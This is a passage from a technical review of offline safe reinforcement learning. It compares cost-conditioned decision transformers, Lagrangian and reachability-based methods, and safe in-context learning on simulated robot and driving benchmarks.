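The result also applies to a model that conditions only on cost. Let $C_{\max}$ be the highest cost of a single step, and define the reward as $1 - c_t/C_{\max}$. A shortfall in return then corresponds to an excess of cost, so the mean cost exceeds the requested cost by at most $C_{\max}$ times the expression above. But this bound is a weak assurance. One of the Run tasks has 200 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a budget of 10. Even with perfect coverage, the bound guarantees an excess below 10 only if $\epsilon$ is less than about 1 in 12,000. In the room with the shortcut, $\epsilon$ is 1 in 10.

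Choosing a better target does not always help. In another of their examples, adapted here to accidents, a careful action avoids an accident 90% of the time and a reckless one 10% of the time, but only a tenth of the logged actions are careful. The accident-free episodes then contain equal numbers of both actions ($0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \times 0.1$). A model given a cost target of 0, the lowest possible, therefore takes the reckless action half the time.

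Coverage can fail even in a deterministic task. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct one with four states in which the number of trajectories needed to learn a good policy grows as $10^{H/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps, reaching ten billion at 20 steps. The right first action leads to a high return only if the agent then repeats an action that the behaviour policy rarely takes, so the log almost never contains a whole episode with the necessary return. A method based on value functions needs only the individual transitions. Adding a cost target makes coverage harder, because the log must contain episodes that match both the return and the cost target.

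Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an exact condition for the part of the problem that comes from luck. Their result applies to any summary $I(\tau)$ of a trajectory, which may be its return, its cost, or both. Suppose the model has learned the log's action probabilities exactly, and the target $z$ occurs in the log with positive probability. The model then hits the target every time if and only if

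$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, I(\tau) = z).$$

Knowing how the episode ended must not help predict how the environment responds to the actions. The shortcut fails this test because the chance of a slip is 0.1 over all shortcut crossings but 0 over those that ended with a cost of 0. The detour passes because nothing random happens on it.

Paster and colleagues also demonstrated the problem in experiments. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, a decision transformer won at most about 57% of games, while conservative Q-learning won 70%. Training the transformer on all five million steps of data instead of 5% of them brought no improvement. They point out that standard benchmarks hide the weakness, since simulated locomotion and Atari games are nearly deterministic. CDT's tasks are also simulated locomotion, so its good results are probably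 little evidence of how well it handles luck. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists this problem among the method's fundamental limitations.

When a model has to work in many rooms, not knowing which task it faces can have the same effect as chance, as Ortega and colleagues warned for target returns. Suppose nothing is random, but the shortcut is dry in nine rooms out of ten and wet in the tenth, and the model's input doesn't reveal which room it is in. The combined log then has the same proportions as before, so it isn't enough for each task to be nearly deterministic. A demonstration that records the cost of the shortcut would identify the room. The model's own history would also identify it, but only after the first accident.

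### Repairs, and whether they carry over to cost

Liu and colleagues knew about lucky trajectories, but their analysis excludes them by assuming that some policy can reliably reproduce every trajectory in the log. For noisier data, they offer two remedies. The first pairs each artificial target with a trajectory near the best safe one, instead of always using the best one. The second is a density filter, which deletes trajectories whose combination of return and cost is rare. They tested both on Drone-Run after giving false low costs to between 0.1% and 2% of the trajectories. CDT stayed within budget in nine of the ten tests. In the other, which used the density filter and 2% false labels, its cost was 1.32 times the budget.

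These remedies work only if good luck is rare, but on the shortcut it is the normal case. A density filter applied to the log of 100 crossings would delete the five slips first, because they are rare, and keep the 45 lucky crossings. The paper also suggests discarding trajectories with improbable transitions, which would have the same effect.

ESPER, a fix by Paster and colleagues, addresses the cause. One network sorts the trajectories into clusters, and a second tries to predict the next state from the history and the cluster. Training adjusts the clusters so that they help predict the agent's actions but not the environment's response. ESPER then replaces each trajectory's return with the average return of its cluster and trains a decision transformer on the new labels. In the game 2048, this raised the best win rate to 81%.

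The ESPER paper tests the method only with returns, but the condition behind it also applies to cost. With average costs, all 50 shortcut crossings would be labelled "return 2, cost 1" and all 50 detours "return 1, cost 0". A request for zero cost would then match only the detour. If the user still asked for 2 points at no cost, CDT's relabelling would now also lead the model to the detour, so the two techniques should complement each other.

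Costs are harder to average than returns, though, because serious accidents are rare. If a route causes an accident once in 1,000 crossings, a log of 500 crossings has a 61% chance of containing no accidents. The average cost in the log would then be zero, and no relabelling could correct it. ESPER also needs a good model of the environment's dynamics, and its results can vary with the clusters it finds. Like the CMDP constraint, an average label also doesn't distinguish a certain cost of 1 from a one-in-ten chance of a cost of 10.

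*ACT* (2023) makes a related change by conditioning on the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. A safety equivalent would need an estimate of expected future cost. CDT is designed to avoid such estimates because they are hard to learn from a log.

Some fixes do not address luck. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drops the consistency condition. At each step, its method sets the target to the best return-to-go that the log contains from the current state, which lets the model combine good parts of different trajectories. The method covers only returns. The natural counterpart for cost would set the target to the lowest cost-to-go in the log, which is 0 for both the shortcut and the detour.

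Another fault lies in what the cost token means. A budget of 10 is an upper limit, but CDT's token is the amount of cost that followed in the log. A model with a cost-to-go of 10 therefore learns mainly from trajectories that cost about 10, although one that cost nothing would also satisfy the user. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such trajectories are scarce and that small errors near the limit cause violations. Their method, B2R, deletes every trajectory over the budget $\kappa$ and shifts the costs-to-go of the rest,

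$$\hat{C}'_t = \hat{C}_t + \big(\kappa - C(\tau)\big),$$

so that all of them start at $\kappa$. The model can then learn from all safe behaviour in the log, and Su and colleagues report that it met the constraint in 35 of 38 tasks. In exchange, it gives up CDT's main advantage, since training fixes the budget. B2R also judges safety by the cost that happened to occur. With a budget of 0, it would keep the 45 lucky shortcuts, and a target return of 2 would select them.

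### Stating a rule instead of a sum

A total cost can't express every constraint. Ten separate steps on the wet floor have the same total cost as ten in a row, but a designer may tolerate brief contact and forbid staying there. *Temporal Logic Specification-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and Li, 2024) replaces the cost-to-go with a measure of how well a trajectory obeys a rule written in signal temporal logic. This formal language has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", each of which can apply to a limited period.

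Every rule assigns a trajectory a robustness value, which is positive if the trajectory obeys the rule and negative if the trajectory breaks it. For a simple condition such as "the robot is outside the wet patch", the value is the robot's distance to the patch's edge, with a minus sign if the robot is inside the patch. "And" and "always" take the minimum of the values they cover, while "or" and "eventually" take the maximum.

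Suppose the distances over six steps are 3, 1, −1, −2, 2 and 4. The value of the rule "always stay dry" is the lowest distance, −2. For the rule "whenever wet, be dry again within two steps", the value at each step is the highest distance among that step and the next two. These values are 3, 1, 2, 4, 4 and 4, and the lowest is 1. The trajectory breaks the first rule because its value is negative, and obeys the second because its value is positive.

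The model, SDT, receives two such values at each step as well as the return-to-go. The prefix value covers the episode so far, and the program computes it from the states the robot has visited. The suffix value covers the rest of the episode and serves as the target. Unlike a cost-to-go, the suffix value can't be updated by subtraction, because it is built from minimums and maximums rather than sums. The user therefore has to set it in advance for every step. A small, constant positive target worked best. Higher targets conflicted with the target return and led to more violations.

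Guo and colleagues tested three rules. In Run, the robot had to stay between the boundaries and correct any speeding within five steps. In Circle, it had to leave the unsafe area within five steps of entering it. Reach added the requirement to visit two goals in order. For comparison, they trained CDT on costs that marked violations of the first two rules.

| Share of episodes that obeyed the rule | Run | Circle | Reach |
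|---|---|---|---|
| Logged trajectories | 20% | 9% | 3% |
| Cloning of the obedient trajectories | 78% | 49% | 34% |
| CDT with costs for violations | 92% | 49% | not tested |
| SDT | 97% | 86% | 76% |

SDT clearly improves on CDT in Circle. Guo and colleagues attribute CDT's weak result partly to the kind of luck Paster and colleagues describe. Whether a step incurs a cost now depends on the previous five steps, so the same action in the same state can have different costs.

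However, nothing checks an action against the rule before the robot acts, and training still consists of predicting logged actions. SDT broke the rule in about one in seven Circle episodes and one in four Reach episodes. The paper counts a method as safe if it obeys the rule more often than cloning does, on the grounds that zero violations are "difficult if not impossible" without a model of the environment. By that standard, a policy that broke the Circle rule in half of its episodes would count as safe.

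The suffix value also describes what happened in a logged episode, including any luck. If the rule is "never slip", nine in ten shortcut crossings satisfy it, so a model with a target return of 2 still takes the shortcut. A user cannot give SDT a new rule at test time either, because its input contains only the values that one formula produces. Changing the formula means recomputing those values for the whole log and training again.

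## Prompted models compared with methods that build in constraints

CDT and SDT both learn by predicting logged actions, and a limit on cost affects them only through their input. Explicit constraint methods put the limit in the training objective or in a filter on actions, so training itself pushes the policy away from costly behaviour. *Adaptable Safe Policy Learning from Multi-task Data with Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) compared the two families on the same logged data and introduced CoPDT, a prompted model designed to recognise which constraint applies.

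### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian method, the standard explicit approach, turns the constraint into a price. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] - \kappa\big),$$

where $\kappa$ is the cost budget and $\lambda \ge 0$ is now the Lagrange multiplier, the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy at the current price. The second takes the policy's average cost $\bar{C}$ and changes the price to

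$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{C} - \kappa)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

In the room with two routes, the shortcut returns 2 at an average cost of 1, and the detour returns 1 at no cost. Suppose the cost budget is 0.5, the step size is 1 and the Lagrange multiplier starts at 0.8.

1. The shortcut is worth $2 - 0.8 = 1.2$ and the detour 1, so the policy takes the shortcut. Its cost is 0.5 over budget, and the price rises to 1.3.
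2. The shortcut is now worth $2 - 1.3 = 0.7$, so the policy switches to the detour. Its cost is 0.5 under budget, and the price falls back to 0.8.

With these numbers, the cycle repeats forever. The average cost over a cycle is exactly 0.5, but if training stops after the first step, the robot keeps a policy whose cost is twice the budget. The best policy takes each route half the time, with a penalty weight of 1, which makes both routes worth the same. Smaller steps and gradual policy changes reduce the swings.

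The price acts on the average cost of a route, slips included, which protects the method from the lucky crossings that would mislead CDT.

An offline learner can't measure $\bar{C}$ directly, so it trains a cost critic, a network that estimates the future cost of each action in each state. The policy may then choose actions that are missing from the log and whose cost the critic underestimates.

### Avoiding unfamiliar actions and hopeless states

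Constraints penalised Q-learning (CPQ) deals with this by making the guesses pessimistic. As Xue and colleagues describe it, training raises the estimated cost of actions that lie outside the log, so the method treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. When an action's estimated cost marks it as unsafe, CPQ sets its estimated reward to zero instead of using a multiplier. This removes the incentive to take the action. If no logged trajectory follows the left wall of the room, the robot stays away from that wall. This can also make a policy useless, because a method that treats too many actions as unsafe may leave hardly any worth taking.

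FISOR drops the budget and aims for no violations at all. It uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory that asks whether the controller can still avoid a violation from a given state. Let $h(s)$ be positive in states that violate the constraint and zero or negative elsewhere. If nothing is random, the feasibility value of a state is

$$V(s) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{t}\ h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

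The maximum finds the worst future moment, and the minimum finds the policy that makes that moment least bad. A state is feasible if $V(s) \le 0$. A robot that is still dry but moving too fast to stop before the wet patch is already in an infeasible state. FISOR learns these values from the log, evaluating only logged actions. It then trains a policy to maximise reward in feasible states without leaving them, and to minimise violations in infeasible states.

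LSPC, introduced in 2025, learns feasibility values in the same way but uses them differently. It first trains a generator that turns a state and a short code into an action, giving more weight to safe logged actions. A second policy then chooses the code that earns the most reward. Since every action comes from the generator, the search for reward stays mostly among actions rated safe in the first stage. A setting controls how far the second policy may go in seeking reward.

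The Lagrangian method and CPQ train for one budget, while FISOR and LSPC have no budget to change.

### When the return target overrides the cost target

CDT accepts a new budget immediately, but it also needs a target return, and the two can conflict. Xue and colleagues tested this on PointButton1, in which a simple robot earns reward by reaching the correct button and incurs costs for collisions and wrong buttons. They ran CDT with every combination of four target returns and four budgets. Raising the target return markedly changed both the robot's reward and its cost, but changing the budget hardly affected the cost.

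Liu and colleagues had found that CDT's cost followed the target cost when the target return was held fixed. The two results come from different tasks, and Xue and colleagues' further tests suggest that the task matters a great deal. CDT adjusted to the budget in only one of four navigation tasks, and in the other three it went far over the tightest budgets. CDT's relabelled trajectories should teach it to put the budget first, but Xue and colleagues argue that these are too few to resolve the conflict.

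### How CoPDT recognises a constraint

When there are several constraints, the model must also infer what counts as a cost. An obvious solution is to give CDT a few steps of an expert demonstration, as in Prompt-DT. Xue and colleagues built this as a baseline called Prompt-CDT.

Short prompts work poorly here because costs are rare. If one step in 50 has a cost, and costs occur independently, a five-step segment has about a 10% chance of containing any. Steps with costs usually come in runs, which lowers the chance further. A target speed, by contrast, shows up in almost every step of a good demonstration.

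CoPDT therefore reads a whole demonstration and sorts its steps by cost, which must be 0 or 1. One network, $p_s$, encodes the safe steps and another, $p_u$, the unsafe ones. The model averages the results into a single description of the task,

$$z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{1}[c_t=0]\,p_s(s_t,a_t,r_t) + \mathbb{1}[c_t=1]\,p_u(s_t,a_t,r_t)\Big),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. During training, three further networks use $z$ to predict the next state, the reward and the cost of logged actions. Good cost predictions require $z$ to contain information about the constraint.

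To check that CoPDT's encoder uses costs, Xue and colleagues collected trajectories from two tasks with the same policy, so that the states and actions had similar distributions. The encoder separated the two tasks, while an ordinary network confused them. Cost labels therefore solve the problem of the two rooms that differ only in where driving is dangerous. However, a demonstration with no costly steps shows only where the demonstrator was safe, and the model still has to infer where the unsafe region begins.

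### A return target that fits the budget

CoPDT also removes the need for a target return from the user. A network learns from the log which returns-to-go occur with a given cost-to-go in a given state, and represents them as a normal distribution. At each step, the program draws 1,000 values from this distribution and takes a high quantile as the target. With the full budget left, the quantile is 0.99, close to the best return that the log makes plausible. It falls in proportion to the remaining budget, to 0.8 when nothing is left. (The printed formula takes a minimum where this behaviour requires a maximum. Read literally, it would keep the quantile at 0.8 as long as any budget remained.)

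On PointButton1, CoPDT stayed within all ten budgets that Xue and colleagues tried, and its cost fell as the budget tightened. However, it earned almost no reward. Its normalised reward, averaged over four budgets, was 0.05, compared with 0.54 for CDT. Its low cost may come partly from rarely pressing any button, including the wrong ones.

In a harder test, Xue and colleagues deleted every trajectory with a cost of 10 or less from the logs of eight tasks and then set a budget of 10, so no remaining trajectory met it. CDT's cost averaged 6.65 times the budget, and it met the budget in one task. CoPDT's cost averaged 1.08 times the budget, and it met the budget in five. Generating a suitable return target evidently helps the model combine safe parts of different trajectories.

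It doesn't solve the problem of luck, because a high quantile of the returns among the logged room crossings with zero cost is about 2, which still selects the shortcut.

### The comparison on 26 tasks

Xue and colleagues used 26 tasks from OSRL, a public benchmark for offline safe RL from the team behind CDT. In 16 tasks, a small robot or car navigates among hazards. In the other ten, a simulated walker, runner or swimmer must stay below a speed limit. The cost budgets were 10, 20, 40 and 80. Costs are divided by the budget, so a value above 1 exceeds the limit.

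The table gives averages over all 26 tasks. The last column counts the tasks whose average cost was at most 1.

| Setting | Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint, several budgets | CPQ | 0.19 | 3.54 | 7 |
| | CDT | 0.56 | 2.19 | 7 |
| | FISOR | 0.36 | 1.37 | 16 |
| | LSPC | 0.42 | 1.88 | 14 |
| | CoPDT | 0.40 | 1.11 | 16 |
| Several constraints, one budget | Multi-task CDT | 0.57 | 4.48 | 4 |
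| | Prompt-CDT | 0.59 | 4.81 | 6 |
| | CoPDT | 0.36 | 1.66 | 11 |
| Several constraints and budgets | Multi-task CDT | 0.57 | 4.20 | 5 |
| | Prompt-CDT | 0.58 | 4.38 | 7 |
| | CoPDT | 0.38 | 1.45 | 16 |

No method's average cost meets the limit in any of the three settings. In the first, CoPDT and FISOR come closest, and they meet the limit in the same number of tasks. In two tasks with a four-legged robot, CPQ has zero cost but a reward of about −1, far below the other methods' rewards, and in one of the car tasks its cost is 19 times the limit. An explicit constraint therefore does not ensure safe behaviour if the estimates behind it are poor.

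In the settings with several constraints, one network handles all 26 tasks. Adding demonstration segments brought Prompt-CDT within the limit in two more tasks than multi-task CDT, but its average cost was slightly higher in both the navigation and speed-limit tasks. Its worst failure was in one of two tasks that use the same cheetah-like robot with different speed limits. With a single budget, its cost was 0.30 under one speed limit and 38.91 under the other, as if it ran at much the same speed in both, which fits the argument about short prompts. CoPDT's costs on these tasks were 1.39 and 0.60. But on the two tasks with the four-legged robot, CoPDT's cost was well above Prompt-CDT's, so its encoder isn't reliable either.

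The separate encoders account for only part of CoPDT's advantage. With several constraints and budgets, removing the encoders raised the average cost from 1.45 to 3.16, but replacing them with a single ordinary encoder that still read a whole demonstration raised it only to 1.60. Removing the generated return target raised the cost to 2.08 but also raised the reward from 0.38 to 0.53. Separate encoders mattered more when the demonstrations were bad. When the demonstrations came from a random policy, CoPDT's average cost was 2.37, compared with 3.19 for the single encoder and 5.31 for Prompt-CDT.

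### How fair the comparison is

The training setup gave the explicit methods an advantage. CPQ had a separate policy for each combination of task and budget, and FISOR and LSPC had a separate policy for each task, while a single CDT or CoPDT policy had to handle four budgets. When one CoPDT network also had to handle all 26 tasks, its average cost was 1.45, close to FISOR's 1.37, and its reward was similar. This is a strong result for the prompted model, though it needed an expert demonstration of each task.

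The scoring favours FISOR less. FISOR can't take a budget, so it earns no extra reward when the budget rises from 10 to 80. Its cost is a more serious weakness. Because its behaviour doesn't depend on the budget, its average cost score of 1.37 over the four budgets works out at about 29 costly steps per episode, although the method aims for none.

Averaging over budgets also hides violations. If the budgets are 10, 20, 40 and 80, a policy with a constant cost of 20 has cost-to-budget ratios of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which average 0.94. It would count as within the limit although its cost is twice the tightest budget. This matters most for methods that don't respond to the budget, but CDT also responded weakly in several tasks.

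The ranking changed when Xue and colleagues tuned settings separately for each task. FISOR was then safer than CoPDT but earned less reward. It met the limit in all 26 tasks, with an average cost of 0.32 and a reward of 0.25, while CoPDT met it in 23, with an average cost of 0.99 and a reward of 0.39. Plain behaviour cloning on the trajectories within budget, trained separately for each task and budget, earned the same average reward as CoPDT at a cost of 0.92, but met the limit in only 18 tasks.

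It is unclear how anyone would do this tuning in a dangerous environment. To find out which setting keeps a policy within its limit, someone normally has to run the policy and measure its cost, which offline learning is meant to avoid. CoPDT has a practical advantage because a user can lower its final quantile without retraining, but the effect is small. With several constraints and budgets, lowering the quantile from 0.9 to 0.5 for all tasks reduced the average cost from 1.49 to 1.39.

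CPQ, FISOR and LSPC also leave out the Lagrangian method itself, so this comparison doesn't show how a multiplier performs against a prompt.

### Several limits at once

*CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) includes that method in a newer comparison, where each task has two or three limits at once, such as a boundary, a maximum speed and a minimum speed. The comparison includes three Lagrangian methods with one multiplier per limit. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag combine the multipliers with a rule that keeps actions close to those in the log, and PDCA updates the policy and the multipliers in turn, using learned estimates of reward and cost.

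Two newer explicit methods can adapt to new budgets without retraining. CAPS trains several policies with different trade-offs between reward and cost and switches between them according to the budget. CCAC gives the budget to both the policy and its value functions, so the cost estimate depends on the budget.

Ni and colleagues' own model, CORMA, is a prompted sequence model that follows CoPDT's approach. For each limit, a separate network predicts the return achievable under that limit. Another network weights these predictions and combines them into one target return. A Mamba network, an alternative to the transformer that needs less computation on long inputs, then predicts the actions.

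The table gives averages over ten tasks. For each task, every cost is divided by its budget and the largest result is used, so 1 is again the limit.

| Method | How the limits enter | Reward | Cost | Tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | multipliers | 80.8 | 1.46 | 1 |
| BEAR-Lag | multipliers | 85.4 | 1.58 | 0 |
| PDCA | multipliers | 83.9 | 1.38 | 2 |
| CAPS | choice among trained policies | 78.6 | 1.02 | 7 |
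| CCAC | input to policy and value functions | 83.4 | 1.04 | 7 |
| CDT with several cost tokens | input | 77.4 | 1.37 | 1 |
| CoPDT with several cost tokens | input and generated return | 84.7 | 1.47 | 1 |
| CORMA | input and one return prediction per limit | 85.0 | 0.94 | 10 |

The Lagrangian methods and the adapted versions of CDT and CoPDT did about equally badly. Results varied more within each family than between the two. CoPDT had the lowest average cost in the paper that introduced it but one of the highest here. CORMA also has the lowest average cost in the study that introduces it. This may partly reflect how much care each group took with competing methods. CoPDT wasn't designed for several simultaneous limits, so Ni and colleagues had to adapt it.

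Other recent methods combine the two approaches. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a Lagrangian-style cost penalty to the training of a constrained decision transformer, which can still be given different cost budgets. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a transformer policy together with estimates of future reward and cost. The paper reports that, across 38 tasks, this method outperformed strong offline baselines and adapted to new cost limits without retraining.

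### One policy for nine driving tasks

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CDCP*, applied both prompted models and methods that build in constraints to many tasks, whereas Xue and colleagues did so only for prompted models. They used nine simulated driving tasks, which combined three levels of road difficulty with three levels of traffic. With each method, they trained one policy for all nine tasks, with a cost limit of 25. CPQ, CDT and COptiDICE (which uses a Lagrange multiplier) received a code identifying the task. Their own model, CDCP, is a diffusion model that generates a short sequence of actions. Its input includes a text description of the task, a piece of an expert demonstration, and targets for reward and cost.

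| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task CPQ | −2.6 | 0.6 | 9 |
| Multi-task COptiDICE | 178.3 | 39.8 | 1 |
| Multi-task CDT | 108.3 | 22.2 | 6 |
| CDCP | 270.5 | 23.1 | 8 |

CPQ stayed within the limit in every task, but its car apparently hardly drove. Its results were identical in sparse and dense traffic, which suggests that the car never got far enough to encounter other vehicles. COptiDICE drove much better but exceeded the limit in eight tasks. CDCP earned the most reward and exceeded the limit in only one task, by a small margin.

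Guan and colleagues attribute the explicit methods' difficulties to errors in the value estimates, which accumulate when one network has to estimate rewards and costs for many tasks. The results fit this explanation, but only CDCP received text and demonstrations, which could also explain why it did better. The study also tested only the best version of each model from training, and choosing that version again requires trials in the environment.

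All nine tasks were used in training, as were all 26 of Xue and colleagues' main tasks and the ten in Ni and colleagues' main comparison. These results show how well each method learns to respect limits covered by its logged data, but not how well it respects new ones.

### Speed limits absent from training

Xue and colleagues tested this by changing the speed limit and leaving the robot and its rewards the same. CoPDT and Prompt-CDT received demonstrations under the new limit but no weight updates.

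| Robot | CoPDT reward | CoPDT cost | Prompt-CDT reward | Prompt-CDT cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 0.99 | 2.18 | 1.10 | 5.16 |
| HalfCheetah (runner) | 1.02 | 0.01 | 1.15 | 7.74 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.52 | 9.96 | 0.70 | 16.14 |

CoPDT had lower costs in every case, but it exceeded the limit with two of the three robots and did worse than policies trained on data from the new tasks. The CoPDT paper describes the method as unsuitable for new constraints without further training.

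They suspected that the model had seen too few similar tasks, since training included only two speed limits per robot. They trained another version with six limits each for the ant and the hopper. The table shows CoPDT's cost with a budget of 10, again as a multiple of the budget.

| Unseen limit | Trained on two limits | Trained on six limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2.52 | 2.18 | 1.56 |
| Ant, 2.40 | 3.28 | 2.34 |
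| Hopper, 0.56 | 9.96 | 0.04 |
| Hopper, 0.35 | 21.68 | 4.57 |

The hopper's limit of 0.56 lies within the range of training limits in both versions, and filling the gap around it reduced violations from almost 100 per episode to fewer than one. Xue and colleagues also describe the ant's limit of 2.52 as interpolation. That is true of the second version, but the first was trained only on 2.57 and 2.62, which are both higher. The limits of 2.40 and 0.35 are lower than any training limit in both versions, and CoPDT still went well over them with six training limits. Limits stricter than any in training are probably the more important case for safety.

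A small amount of new training helped more. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained CoPDT on ten expert trajectories under a new speed limit, with a budget of 10. They tried updating all the weights and updating only a low-rank correction, and compared both with a new model trained from scratch on the same trajectories. In four of five speed-limit tasks, both kinds of fine-tuning gave clearly better reward and safety than training from scratch. In the fifth, the pretrained model was already safe under the new limit and fine-tuning made it worse, probably because ten trajectories covered too little of the task.

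Pretraining helped less when the new task was less similar to the pretraining tasks. In one test, the ant had to run in a circle, with a cost that depended on its position instead of its speed. CoPDT still gained a little from its pretraining, while Prompt-CDT became less safe than a model trained from scratch. For robots with new bodies, Xue and colleagues first had to train new input networks. Updating all the weights then led to safer behaviour than training from scratch. These gains come from changing the weights, so they are evidence for pretraining more than for prompting.

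### No explicit method on the same unseen tasks

Two of the 2026 studies also include tests beyond the training data, but neither compares a prompted model with an explicit method on those tests. Guan and colleagues trained on sparse and medium traffic and tested on dense traffic, with a few demonstrations and no weight updates. CDCP, which was compared only with another diffusion model, stayed within the limit on medium and hard roads and was close to it on easy roads.

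Ni and colleagues tested new combinations of budgets on familiar tasks, and compared only sequence models. The combinations they call severe differ from the training budgets by at most 15%, as a root-mean-square average over the limits. In their nine-task test, the difference was at most 5%. CORMA's average cost was 0.97, but CDT's rose to 1.85. In one task, CDT's cost was 2.50, compared with 1.22 in the main comparison. A budget change this small can't raise the normalised cost of an unchanged policy by more than about 10%, so either CDT reacted erratically to slightly different inputs or the two experiments differed in some other way.

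A fair test would also retrain the explicit methods. The old logs for a speed-limit task contain the robot's movements, so someone who knows the new limit could recompute the costs and train CPQ or FISOR on the same data. Xue and colleagues did not include this baseline, which would show how much safety a user gives up by prompting an existing model instead of retraining.

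## Safety while the model adapts to an unseen task

When a user prompts CoPDT with a demonstration under a new speed limit, the demonstrator knew the limit. But when a robot enters a new room, perhaps nobody knows where the floor is wet, so the robot has to find the wet patches by driving into them.

Moeini and colleagues call this problem safe in-context reinforcement learning (safe ICRL). A model with fixed weights attempts the same unseen task $K$ times, and its context holds everything that has happened so far, including the costs. Its return should rise from episode to episode while its expected cost stays within the budget $\kappa$:

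$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\tau_k)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau_k)] \le \kappa \ \text{ for every } k .$$

The limit applies to each episode separately, so the first episode has to meet the same limit as the last, even though the model knows nothing about the task when it starts. If the limit applied only to the average, a robot with a limit of 3 could incur a cost of 20 on its first crossing and 1 on each of the next nine, and still comply.

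### Learning about hazards by paying for them

SafeDarkRoom adds hazards to the dark room. In one version, a 9 by 9 grid contains a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles. The agent observes only its own position, incurs a cost of 1 each time it steps on an obstacle, and earns a reward of 1 at the goal, which ends the episode. If the obstacles were spread evenly, a direct walk from the centre to a corner would cross about two of them.

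In an ordinary dark room, a failed search wastes only time. In this version, the agent learns about hazards from the costs it incurs, so if it has incurred none, it knows only that the cells it has visited are safe.

An agent that counts its costs can still stay within a positive budget in this room, if the budget covers at least one collision. With a budget of 2, it can explore until it has hit two obstacles and then keep to cells it knows to be free. This works because the budget covers each collision, the agent notices each one at once, and it has a safe way to stop exploring. If the budget is 0 or smaller than the cost of a single collision, any step onto an unknown cell risks exceeding it.

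The hazards in the other tasks are hidden in similar ways. In Point and Car, simulated robots drive to a goal without the range sensors that normally detect the goal and the obstacles. In HalfCheetah and Ant, a running robot incurs costs above a speed limit it can't observe, so it can find the limit only by exceeding it.

### One multiplier for all episodes

Moeini and colleagues' method, SCARED (Safe Contextual Adaptive Reinforcement via Exact-penalty Dual), doesn't learn from logs. The model acts in the training tasks and learns from the results, which is called online pretraining:

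1. A program draws a training task and a cost budget. The model then plays 50 episodes in SafeDarkRoom, or 20 in the other environments, with the whole history in its context.
2. At the start of each episode the cost-to-go returns to the full budget, and it falls with every cost.
3. From the stored histories, one critic learns to estimate future reward and another to estimate future cost.
4. The policy changes so as to increase the estimated reward, with a penalty on estimated cost in episodes that went over budget.

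The user sets a budget but no target return, so the two can't conflict as they did in CDT.

A Lagrange multiplier, the weight that many explicit constraint methods put on cost, sets the size of the penalty. Since every episode has its own constraint, the textbook approach would give each episode its own multiplier. This requires fixing the number of episodes in advance, and if some training runs are shorter, the multipliers for later episodes receive fewer updates. Moeini and colleagues found this approach unstable.

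A single ordinary multiplier has a different fault. Suppose the budget is 3 and the expected costs of three episodes are 5, 3 and 1. The excesses are 2, 0 and −2, which add up to zero, so the saving in the third episode cancels the violation in the first. The multiplier also keeps penalising cost in the third episode, which is already well within budget. SCARED therefore counts only the excess:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} R(\tau_k)\Big] - \lambda \sum_{k} \max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[C(\tau_k)] - \kappa\big).$$

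After each change of policy, the multiplier moves according to the worst episode:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\ \lambda + \eta \max_{k}\big(\mathbb{E}[C(\tau_k)] - \kappa\big)\Big).$$

In the example, the penalty is $2\lambda$ and the multiplier rises by $2\eta$. It keeps rising until episodes no longer exceed the budget on average.

The implementation is somewhat stricter than these formulas. It uses the actual costs of the stored episodes instead of expected costs, so the multiplier depends on the highest-cost episode in each history. On average, that episode's cost is at least as high as the highest expected cost.

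### What Theorem 1 says

Moeini and colleagues prove that this shortcut still addresses the original constrained problem under two assumptions. The first is that expected return and cost are bounded and change continuously with the policy, and that some policy solves the constrained problem. The second is that there is no duality gap, which means that with the right multipliers, one for each episode, the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one.

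A fixed point is a policy and a multiplier that neither update would change. Under the assumptions, the policy at every fixed point meets the budget in every episode and earns the highest return possible under that constraint. Every optimal policy is also part of a fixed point whose multiplier is at least as large as the largest of the separate multipliers.

The first half has a short proof. If any episode were over budget on average, the multiplier would rise, so the pair wouldn't be a fixed point. With every episode within budget the penalty is zero, and a policy that maximises $L$ then earns at least as much as any other policy that meets the constraints. For the other half, a price as high as the highest separate multiplier makes it unprofitable to exceed the budget in any episode. Optimisation theory calls this an exact penalty, hence the method's name. (The theorem allows any larger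 multiplier as well. That is slightly too strong, because if the optimal policy is below budget in every episode, the update lowers any positive multiplier.)

Moeini and colleagues do not prove that training reaches a fixed point. For unseen tasks, it matters more that training can compute returns and costs only on the training tasks, although they state the constrained problem for a new task. A policy at a fixed point meets the budget on average over the training tasks, but the theorem does not bound its cost in a room with a different layout.

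### SCARED in unfamiliar rooms

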